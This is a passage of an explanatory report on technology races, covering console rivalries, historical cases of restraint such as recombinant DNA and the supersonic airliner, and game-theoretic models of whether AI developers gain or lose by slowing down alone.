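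Exclusive games can still help a late company enter the market. Microsoft bought the studio Bungie in 2000 and kept its game *Halo* for the Xbox. Corts and Lederman estimate that ten exclusive games raised a console's monthly sales by about 30,500 on average, compared with about 14,200 for ten games available on every console. Lee (2013), in *Vertical Integration and Exclusivity in Platform and Two-Sided Markets*, simulated the sixth console generation without exclusive games. Hardware sales would have been 7 percent higher, software sales 58 percent higher, and consumers $1.5 billion better off. But Sony, which was already ahead, would have been the only console maker to gain, so exclusive games seem to have protected the late entrants.

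Prieger and Hu disagree. They studied the same three consoles and found that one more exclusive game adds virtually nothing to demand. Corts and Lederman object to their method, which assumes that a player might enjoy a game more or less depending on whether other consoles have it. Both findings could still be partly right. In the late 1990s, the top 5 percent of titles earned more than half of the industry's software revenue, so a hit like *Halo* may increase demand for a console a great deal even if an ordinary exclusive adds nothing.

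Exclusives also cost console makers money. Levakov (2023), in *Estimating the effect of exclusivity on multi-sided markets*, found that exclusivity reduces a game's total sales, so console makers should expect to compensate the studios. He also found that each further exclusive helps the console less. A company that launches late can catch up through exclusives only if it has money, as Microsoft did and Sega didn't.

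### Consoles on the four tests

New companies entered the console market, as we would expect in a race, at least up to 2001. Sony developed the PlayStation after Nintendo abandoned a joint project with it in 1991. Microsoft entered partly because its executives feared that the PlayStation 2 would replace the personal computer in people's living rooms. Since then, no company has established itself as a fourth major console maker. Google tried with Stadia, which streamed games over the internet, but closed it in January 2023, a little over three years after launch. This fits the patent-race models, in which a firm that is far enough behind gives up.

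Rivals sometimes made one another hurry. Sega moved the Saturn's launch forward by almost four months because of the PlayStation, and Microsoft planned the Xbox 360 to beat Sony. But console generations have grown longer, which they should not have done if such pressure usually set the pace. Sony replaced its first PlayStation after five years, its second after six, and its third and fourth after seven each. Microsoft replaced the first Xbox after four years and the next two after eight and seven. Nintendo replaced the Switch after eight. Console makers share reasons to wait that have mostly outweighed the wish to be first: better graphics now cost more to produce and impress players less, and a console that has been on sale for years earns good royalties.

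Sony and Microsoft now seem to be in little hurry to launch their next consoles. Microsoft will send early versions of its next console, Project Helix, to studios in 2027 but has announced no price or release date, according to VICE's *Xbox Shares New Project Helix Details on PC Games and Backward Compatibility*. VICE's *New Report Teases Xbox Handheld and Project Helix Release Windows* cites a Fortune report that Microsoft is aiming for the end of 2028. Sony has not formally unveiled a PlayStation 6, but its finance chief said in November 2026 that work was "progressing as scheduled", according to Croft (2026) in *PS6 Development on Track, Sony Making 'Solid Progress' Towards Next-Gen*.

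Sony's chief executive, Hiroki Totoki, said the company had "not yet decided" when to launch the PS6 or at what price, according to indy100's *PS6 LIVE*. Memory chips are scarce and expensive, and T3's *Xbox reveals key Project Helix details* mentions estimates of more than $1,000 for either console. If Sony or Microsoft believed that launching a year before the other would decide the generation, it might accept a heavy loss on each console to do so. But each can see that the other faces the same costs, and either could change its plans once the other names a date.

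Both can wait partly because their customers have large collections of games. Microsoft plans to let Helix run games from four generations of Xbox. *Market Leadership Through Technology*, a study of handheld consoles, found that running old games lets a company carry part of its network effect over to a new machine, though studios then make fewer new games for it. The old games also matter less when the new machine is a large technical advance. A company that keeps its customers this way is less threatened by a rival that launches first.

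The record on corner-cutting is mixed. The Xbox 360 is the strongest example, and Sega put the Saturn on sale before most of its games were ready. Most other consoles launched without serious faults, even when a rival was only days or weeks away. Console makers can evidently also ship faulty hardware without a race. The Switch's controllers registered movements that the player hadn't made, one of the best-known faults of recent years, but Nintendo launched the console more than three years after the PlayStation 4 and with no rival console about to appear.

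Consoles offer the weakest support for the claim that developers are penalized for waiting. The Super Nintendo came out two years after the Genesis and outsold it. The Switch 2 came out more than four and a half years after the PlayStation 5. VGC reports that it has sold over six million more units than the PlayStation 5 had at the same point after launch, though shortages had limited PlayStation 5 sales.

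Some late consoles fared badly. The GameCube and the first Xbox launched about a year after the PlayStation 2 and sold 22 million and 24 million units. When they arrived, Sony's machine was already popular and also ran the original PlayStation's games. Launching late did almost no harm when the earlier console had attracted few buyers, as with the 3DO and the Wii U. The harm from waiting therefore depended on how well the earlier console had sold by the time the next one arrived, and a company could watch those sales before deciding whether to hurry.

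A company with other income or savings could also survive losing a generation. Nintendo recovered from the GameCube and the Wii U, and Microsoft from its first Xbox. Sega had neither after the Saturn. It launched the Dreamcast in America before its rivals launched their competing consoles, but stopped making consoles about eighteen months later, in 2001, and became a publisher of games for its former rivals' machines.

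## Which powerful technologies set off no race, or one that was stopped?

Electricity gave people far more power than any phone or game console, but it is hard to name a country that fell permanently behind because another had electricity first. Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) that the same is true of most important technologies. A few people got rich from electricity, cars and computers, and some of their home towns became industrial centres. But he says the overall balance of power among countries didn't change, and every developed country now has all three. Each technology developed through a long series of improvements, which gave latecomers time to copy the leaders.

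Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. When the United States built the atomic bomb, its enemies had nothing that could do even half as much, whereas when it built stealth bombers, they still had bombers, though easier to detect. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, since a developer two years behind still has a system that is only slightly worse.

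AI would resemble the bomb only if progress became abrupt. If an AI system could improve its own design, and each improved version could make the next improvement faster, a country six months behind might suddenly find its rival centuries ahead. But Alexander doubts that anyone would benefit from winning such a race, because the winner would have no time to check that the system still did what its makers wanted.

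Even the atomic bomb fits his account only at the start. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin in 1948. After 1949 both countries had them and competed over numbers, explosive power and missiles, so the country that was behind still had nuclear weapons, just fewer or worse ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that even before the digital era, new weapons spread quickly to other countries able to build them.

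Alexander acknowledges that a temporary lead can still matter if a war breaks out while it lasts. The United States dominated car making in the first half of the twentieth century. In the Second World War, American forces moved by truck while the German army still relied heavily on horses. But Germany was also short of oil and had a smaller industrial base, so better car designs alone would not have helped it much.

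### Companies, countries and the spread of technology

Alexander's argument is mainly about countries, but a contest that hardly affects a country can ruin one of its companies. Thomas Edison's company opened a power station in New York in 1882 that supplied direct current. A few years later George Westinghouse began selling alternating current, which could travel much farther. The two companies competed hard, and Edison's side told the public that alternating current was deadly. Alternating current won even though Edison's company had started first. In 1892 Edison's company merged with a competitor to form General Electric, which sold alternating current too.

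Alexander himself later remarked that companies compete much harder than countries do. His *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts for the sake of argument that the two countries are racing. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, had offered individual AI researchers as much as $1 billion, while the American agency responsible for stopping chip smuggling to China had about $50 million a year. The comparison is loose, because that agency's budget is only a small part of American spending on competition with China. Still, a company may be desperate to keep a lead that makes little difference to its country. Such a company has a commercial reason to hurry, but it can't also claim that national security requires it to.

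For countries, inventing a technology first may matter less than using it widely. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, recalls that American officials in the 1980s feared Japan would overtake the United States by dominating consumer electronics and semiconductors, but Japan did not overtake it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the book Wellisz reviews, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why by comparing three industrial revolutions. He finds that economic leadership went to the country that most quickly spread a general-purpose technology, one with uses in most industries, throughout its economy.

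Suppose a new machine raises a firm's output by 20 percent. If a tenth of firms in the country that invented it use the machine after ten years, national output is about 2 percent higher. A country that started later but has the machine in half of its firms gains about 10 percent. In a similar way, Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to the spread of machine tools and mass production methods among American manufacturers. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips, but American businesses made wider use of computers.

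Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book is about how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, made Britain the most productive economy, and that it doesn't try to fully explain why Britain became a great power. Three industrial revolutions are also a small sample, and evidence about productivity over several decades is of little use for judging a weapon that could decide a war in a week. Still, Ding's finding removes one common reason for countries to rush, because a country that is late to invent something can make up for it if it has enough engineers and managers who know how to use the invention.

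### Imagined races

*Are you really in a race?*, by the existential risk researcher Haydn Belfield, describes two cases in which people hurried to beat a rival who wasn't racing. One was the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years because he feared how people might use it. But German scientists had discovered fission by the time war approached, and in August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of US GDP.

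Germany decided against a large bomb programme in June 1942. Its leaders expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The Americans did not know this. By late 1944, an American intelligence team following the armies through Europe had found that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the American project only because he feared Germany, then asked to leave. He seems to have been the only scientist who quit for that reason. The others kept working, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

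Belfield thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, since the United States would have found it harder to justify the cost in peacetime. That is speculative. It is clearer that the project, meant to win a race that did not exist, started one with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had only a small programme during the war, but they tested a bomb in 1949 with a great deal of help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, calls the Soviet response one of the two clearest examples of a country's project provoking a rival, along with the space race.

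The belief in a "missile gap", a Soviet lead over the United States, began with better evidence. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, turned down RAND's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about forty.

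Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Ellsberg realised that the Soviets had passed up their only chance to build enough missiles to threaten a disarming first strike. Belfield estimates that the false alarm brought the American build-up forward by about five years. This is probably an overestimate, because President Eisenhower had already given long-range missiles top priority in 1955. The United States had made a similar mistake with aircraft. Belfield reports that it built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers while overestimating the Soviet one, and that the Soviets only ever made 93 of their M-4 bomber.

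Two hand-picked stories can't show that people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield has accepted this objection and says he meant the stories as a warning. He also mentions a case in which the Americans underestimated a rival. They thought the Soviet Union would need about ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four.

The stories do show that developers can hurry without a rival. In Grace's Trojan horse analogy, the cities had neighbours who were also pulling in horses, but the Americans of 1944 were trying to beat a country that had given up on building a bomb. Starting in 1941 was reasonable, because nobody could rule out a German bomb then. Germany is a weaker reason for continuing at full speed after November 1944.

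### Scientists and governments that held back

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. No law required anyone to stop, but other laboratories complied, as far as anyone knows. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued detailed rules the following year.

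Scientists badly wanted to do these experiments, so low demand doesn't explain the pause. But the pause lasted only about seven months for most of the experiments, and companies had hardly begun to see a product in the technique. Once they did, a race started quickly. By 1978 several teams were trying to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard team went to a British germ-warfare laboratory because the American rules required such strict containment for its experiment. Genentech, a new company in California, succeeded first. The rules did not cover its method, which was to build the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The scientists at Asilomar had made the work safer and somewhat slower, but they had not removed the reward for finishing first.

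Human reproductive cloning never set off a race. Dolly the sheep, whose birth Scottish scientists announced in 1997, was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Dozens of countries banned the cloning of babies. The United States never passed a federal ban but refused to fund the work. A few people said they would go ahead, and Clonaid, a company founded by a religious sect, claimed a cloned baby in 2002 but never offered proof. The United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, so countries held back without a treaty requiring them to.

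Low demand probably explains the lack of a race to clone humans better than restraint does. Most infertile couples can use IVF or donated eggs and sperm, so few people have much reason to want a clone. A doctor who tried to make one would probably have caused many miscarriages and might have gone to prison.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives a better example of restraint, the genetic modification of people. Katja Grace says it could make a country more competitive, but countries have barely pursued it and have not needed an explicit agreement to hold back. A Chinese court sent the scientist He Jiankui to prison after he edited the genes of human embryos, leading to the birth of twins in 2018. The temptation may be weaker than it sounds, though, because nobody yet knows how to edit an embryo to make a child reliably cleverer or healthier than others.

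#### Biological weapons

In November 1969, before any treaty required it, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stock. More than 100 countries later joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly ran what Belfield calls the largest biological weapons programme in history. In Belfield's account, the Soviets raced partly because their leaders thought the Americans were ahead and would cheat, although Nixon had already closed the American programme.

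This is one of the clearest cases of a rival refusing to follow, but holding back seems to have harmed the United States very little. The Soviet Union never attacked it with biological weapons, and American nuclear weapons gave the Soviets a strong reason not to. Most of the people known to have died from the Soviet programme lived near a military plant in Sverdlovsk, where an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in 1979.

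The American armed forces also had limited use for germs, which act slowly and can drift back towards the side that releases them. Nixon's decision made strategic sense too, because a rich country with nuclear weapons gains nothing from developing a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy. Low demand explains much of the American decision, but it can't explain why the Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, kept developing biological ones.

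#### The supersonic airliner

The American supersonic airliner program began as part of a race. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde. In June 1963 Pan Am, then the leading American international airline, said it had reserved six, and President Kennedy announced an American competitor the next day. Boeing won the contract with a design for a bigger, faster plane than Concorde. The Soviet Union was building its own supersonic airliner, the Tu-144.

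Congress ended the American supersonic airliner project in March 1971, after the government had spent about $1 billion. Opponents objected to the cost, the noise and possible damage to the ozone layer, while supporters warned that the country would lose its leadership in aviation. The Soviet Union continued with the Tu-144, and Britain and France with Concorde. But the Tu-144 carried passengers for only about seven months. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, all with the national carriers of Britain and France, and taxpayers in the two countries never recovered the development costs. Boeing laid off thousands of workers after the American project ended, but went on to sell more than 1,500 of its slower 747s.

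Demand for supersonic airliners was low because they burned too much fuel per passenger and many countries would not allow their sonic booms over land. The country that dropped out therefore did better than the ones that finished. This was not obvious in 1971, when supporters of the project expected airlines to buy hundreds of the planes. If Congress had believed that warning about falling behind, it would have paid far more to win a very small market.

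### Technologies that few people pursued

Grace lists many other technologies that she thinks people have developed or adopted much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. These technologies include fracking, genetically modified food, new recreational drugs and large areas of medicine. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She adds that countries with quite different cultures have often become cautious about the same things.

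AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises research by Jeffrey Heninger on three of these technologies. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away. In a vaccine challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can show much sooner whether a vaccine works. The cost estimates in the table come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

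| Technology | Who held back | Estimated cost | Did others go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering | Scientists and campaigners opposed even small experiments | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | No country has deployed it |
| Nuclear power | Italy banned it, Germany phased it out, and American rules made plants far dearer | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Yes, notably France |
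| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Only after regulators had approved several vaccines |

These figures describe what society may have lost, not what any developer gave up. AI Impacts admits this is the biggest weakness in its case. A country that cooled the planet would pay for it alone while everyone benefited. Pfizer might not have earned much more by selling its COVID-19 vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that fast. AI Impacts therefore can't tell whether the incentive was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Some developers who seem to have shown restraint may simply have had nobody willing to pay them.

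COVID-19 vaccines offer a better test of whether developers will hold back during a real race. Russia approved its vaccine in August 2020 without waiting for a large trial. The next month, nine Western companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and worked. Pfizer and its partner BioNTech kept the promise and later sold billions of doses. But they gave up little by waiting, because regulators in their main markets would probably have rejected a vaccine without that evidence.

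Some powerful technologies set off no race even though nobody was deliberately holding back. Grace points out that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone, so penicillin was extremely valuable. If power attracts rivals, there should have been a rush to develop it. Hardly anyone tried for 11 years, apparently because few people saw what it could do.

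Such cases may be common. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in technology law, writes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people have often delayed or abandoned promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable. He has collected about 160 candidates, though he says many need much more investigation. For example, petrol cars may have displaced early electric cars partly because of fashion, but electric cars also had poor batteries. If the batteries were the reason, nobody chose to hold the technology back.

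### What separates these cases from races

The clearest difference between technologies that set off races and those that didn't is whether an individual developer could expect to profit from being earlier than others. Genentech could sell insulin and Apple could sell phones, but nobody could charge the world for a cooler climate. Recombinant DNA is especially useful evidence because the reward changed while the technology stayed much the same. Biologists who had paused together in 1974 were racing one another within four years.

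Like the drug companies that learned from each other's results, countries have less reason to hurry when they can copy the leader. A country that electrified ten years late could buy the same generators as everyone else, and these were often better and cheaper than the earlier ones. Microsoft could not catch up in smartphones as easily by spending money, because app developers had already chosen other systems.

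Social norms and regulators can deter developers from going first even when they could profit from it. AI Impacts argues that a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics might not have survived the scandal. Regulators are also cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for rejecting something useful. If the same rules bind every domestic competitor, as the FCC's refusal of frequencies did for American cellular companies, none of them gains by going first. But one country's rules and norms don't bind developers in another. Italy gave up nuclear power while France built dozens of reactors. This started no race, because French power stations did not make Italian ones any less useful.

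Restraint in building weapons reassures rivals only if they believe in it, so it matters a great deal what they can see. The Soviet Union could read Nixon's announcement but had no inspectors to confirm it, and the Americans could not count Soviet missiles until they had good satellite photographs. Airliner makers and biologists worked much more openly, so they had less need to guess what their rivals were doing.

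Holding back is also easier before anyone has a working product. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulation can prevent an innovation more easily than it can stop one from spreading, because a country that copies an existing technology has the designs and knows that it works. Biologists paused recombinant DNA research before there was an industry to object. The supersonic airliner is an exception, since Congress stopped it after eight years of work. One decision was enough because the government was paying for most of the project. No single decision could have stopped smartphones, which many companies in several countries were developing with their own money.

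## When does holding back alone cost a developer, and when is it still the better choice?

The United States was alone in giving up its supersonic airliner and lost little, while Microsoft released a modern smartphone system late and never caught up. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain both outcomes with a few numbers.

### Two developers and one prize

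Suppose two developers are working on the same technology, and each chooses to be fast or slow without knowing the other's choice. They split a prize worth 100 if they move at the same pace, but if only one is fast, it takes the whole prize. If at least one is fast, there is a probability p of a disaster, in which case neither gets the prize and each loses 200.

A lone fast developer therefore gets 100 with probability 1 − p and loses 200 with probability p, so it can expect 100 − 300p. The other payoffs follow in the same way:

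| A developer's choice | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 100 − 300p | 50 − 250p |
| Slow | 50 | −200p |

When p is 0.1, a developer facing a slow rival gets 70 by being fast and 50 by being slow. Against a fast rival, it gets 25 by being fast and loses 20 by being slow. This is a *prisoner's dilemma* because each developer does better by being fast whatever the other does, yet both end up with 25 when they could have had 50 by both being slow.

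When p is 0.3, being fast against a slow rival yields only 10, less than the 50 from being slow too, so a developer that expects its rival to be slow would rather be slow. Against a fast rival it would still rather be fast, because it loses 25 instead of 60. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. The game becomes a stag hunt when p rises above 1/6, the point where 100 − 300p equals 50.

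In the stag hunt, a developer will choose to be slow if it is confident enough that its rival will be slow too. How confident it has to be depends on the payoffs. It needs to be 80 percent sure when p is 0.2, 47 percent sure when p is 0.3 and 20 percent sure when p is 0.5. Inspections or published plans could provide that confidence, so no punishment would be needed.

In the prisoner's dilemma, being sure that its rival will be slow doesn't give a developer a reason to be slow too. When p is 0.1, it would still gain 20 by being fast. Somebody has to make being fast less attractive. A penalty of a little over 20 would turn the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 45 would make being slow the better choice whatever the rival did.

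People who favour racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to those who favour racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of thinking. The paper disputes the view, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. Someone who mistakes a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma can cause the race they feared. Mateusz cites an American commission that urged Congress to fund an effort like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mateusz found little sign that China was trying to gain a decisive advantage through AGI, and warned that the American project might prompt China to start.

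#### When a fast rival is no reason to hurry

A developer that is slow while its rival is fast gives up 50(1 − p). The loss of 200 doesn't appear in that expression, so a developer that expected its rival to be fast would not choose to be slow even if the disaster were a thousand times worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that players race however large the catastrophe is.

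But this assumes that the chance of disaster is the same whether one developer is fast or both are. Under that assumption, a developer that slows down alone doesn't make anyone safer, including itself.

Suppose instead that each fast developer adds an independent risk p of disaster. If both are fast, the chance of disaster is 2p − p², and slowing down is the better reply to a fast rival when p is above 1/5. When p is 0.3, two fast developers face a 51 percent chance of disaster, and each can expect to lose 77.5. A developer that slows down alone can expect to lose only 60, even though its rival takes the whole prize if nothing goes wrong.

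Much therefore depends on how much danger a second careless developer adds. A second one may add very little if the danger comes only from whoever finishes first. But if the danger comes from accidents during development, like the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, each additional careless developer adds to it.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Real developers can be a little careless or very careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each choose how much safety to give up. The paper came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, and most later models of AI races build on it or respond to it.

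Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and if e is 1, another team's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

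Suppose everyone knows everyone's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. Call the leader's safety level s. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It will accept second place as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the follower from overtaking it, which is Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

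With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can set its safety level no higher than 0.2 before the follower would gain by overtaking it, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake the leader. That would be worth 0.2 to the follower, no more than it gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5).

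Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that refuses to compete, but their payoffs show what would happen. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and commits to full safety, and the follower sees this. The follower can then win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to go lower. With enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to slightly over 20 percent, even though the leader loses the race.

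Holding back alone hurts a leader that hates to lose, because its expected payoff falls from 0.2 to zero. With enmity of 0.5, the leader gets almost the same payoff from losing safely as it would have got from winning (0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4). Holding back alone helps less when there are several followers, because they then have to compete with one another.

#### More teams and more information

In the same model, teams take fewer risks when they know less. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

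| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When a team knows that a rival is just behind, it can see that even a little extra caution could lose it the race. If it knows nothing about anyone's capability, it has less reason to think that a small cut in safety will decide the result. Armstrong and colleagues found that it was always safest for no team to know any team's capability. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

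Adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than taking risks. Only weak teams are then reckless, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 2, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

### What later models change

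In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and a number for how decisive a lead is. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time if that number is 1, and 98 percent of the time if it is 20. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive.

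Luck also changes whether it is safer for countries to know each other's capabilities. Countries that learn them may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that, unless small leads are very decisive, the first effect is stronger and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In the earlier model, the opposite was true at high enmity.

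*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that choose, in each period, whether to deploy a technology they only partly understand or wait and keep learning about it. A draft of the paper compares the countries to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and two who are level may not risk cheating. A runner who is some way behind but still has a chance is the most tempted to cheat by cutting across the grass.

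The lagging country uses the risky technology only if it has a reasonable chance of winning and losing would be very bad for it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* were less careful when they lagged, but they also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which suggests that some people will be careful if the other side is.

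Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one of their examples, both countries deploy the most powerful version they can if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Above that, the laggard waits, and above about 20 percent the leader waits too. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once both countries are deploying the most powerful version they can, further safety research does reduce the danger.

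#### Firms that can answer each other

In recent models, developers can change speed in response to a rival, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge.

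The outcome depends on how the risk compares with what the firms gain by racing. In one of their examples, racing makes each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time if both firms race, and by 1 if only one does. Fudenberg and Koh express the risk as a rate on the same scale, and there are three cases:

- Below 0.5, the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both keep to a safe pace, as in a stag hunt.
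- Above 1, a safe pace can last, but racing at all times cannot, because a firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival that never did.

In the first case, both firms earn more by racing together than by holding back together, so they face no dilemma. Everybody else may still be worse off, because the firms in the model care only about their own lost profits.

When the risk is 0.9, a firm that is slightly ahead loses very little by slowing down against a rival that never does. Its expected payoff is 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5 percent less than the 0.3448 it would expect from racing. The loss is small because 0.9 is close to the level at which slowing down alone would earn more than racing, but it shows that a race can continue even when a firm would lose little by leaving it.

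Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. At some levels of risk, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if rivals can respond soon enough. The teams in "Racing to the Precipice" choose once and can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to compete. Firms that can respond can use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

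#### One restrained laboratory among three

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much restraint by one AI laboratory would achieve compared with a rule for all of them. A laboratory that hurries endangers the others but counts only the risk to itself, and it also improves its own chance of winning the market. As a result, in Gan's main example, a laboratory requires 33 times as much reduction in risk to accept each month of delay as the industry would if it made the decision jointly.

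The table covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field.

| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | about 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

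If one of the three developers adopts the slow pace alone, its rivals slow only partway to that pace, and the risk falls much less than it would under a common rule. A small slowdown by that developer might even make its rivals speed up, if the prize is small compared with what they would earn anyway.

These figures illustrate how the incentives work and are not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He made an assumption about how much computing power racing laboratories put into research, and set the strength of the contest to match. Comparing lone restraint with a common rule is more useful than any single number.

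### Would someone else build it anyway?

In all these models, a rival is ready to take the prize. The history of invention suggests that there often is one. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, argued in 1961 that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 such cases, most with two discoverers and a few with as many as nine.

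The legal scholar Mark Lemley made a similar argument about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012). He reviewed famous inventions such as the telephone, the light bulb and the aeroplane, and concluded that two or more teams had reached almost every important one at about the same time. Thompson and Kuhn put the share of overlapping patent applications at only about 10 percent, but they included ordinary patents as well as famous ones and counted only applications filed close together.

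This is good evidence that a single inventor is rarely indispensable, but weaker evidence that a technology is inevitable. Ogburn, Thomas and Merton collected cases of repeated discovery, so their lists can't show how often nobody else was trying. Two discoveries may also count as a pair even if they are many years apart. And the second team may not be independent of the first. News that something works can persuade others to try it, and the Soviet Union built its atomic bomb with the help of spies.

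#### Preventing and delaying

People who say "someone else will build it" usually mean that one developer can't prevent a technology by holding back, which is often true. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries working towards AGI. If each independently had a 5 percent chance of going ahead regardless of the danger, the chance that at least one would do so would be over 97 percent. The least cautious developer then decides for everyone, which philosophers call the "unilateralist's curse".

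A developer that can't prevent a technology may still be able to delay it. Suppose each team would need ten years on average to succeed alone, and breakthroughs come at random. With two teams, the first success comes after five years on average. If one team quits, the average wait becomes ten years. If one of five teams quits, the wait grows by six months, and if one of ten quits, it grows by about six weeks. With 72 teams, the delay is less than a day.

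Real teams are not equal, though. A team that is two years ahead of the rest could delay the technology by up to two years by dropping out, if the others don't need its results. The number of programmes is of little use for estimating this delay unless we also know how many of them are near the front.

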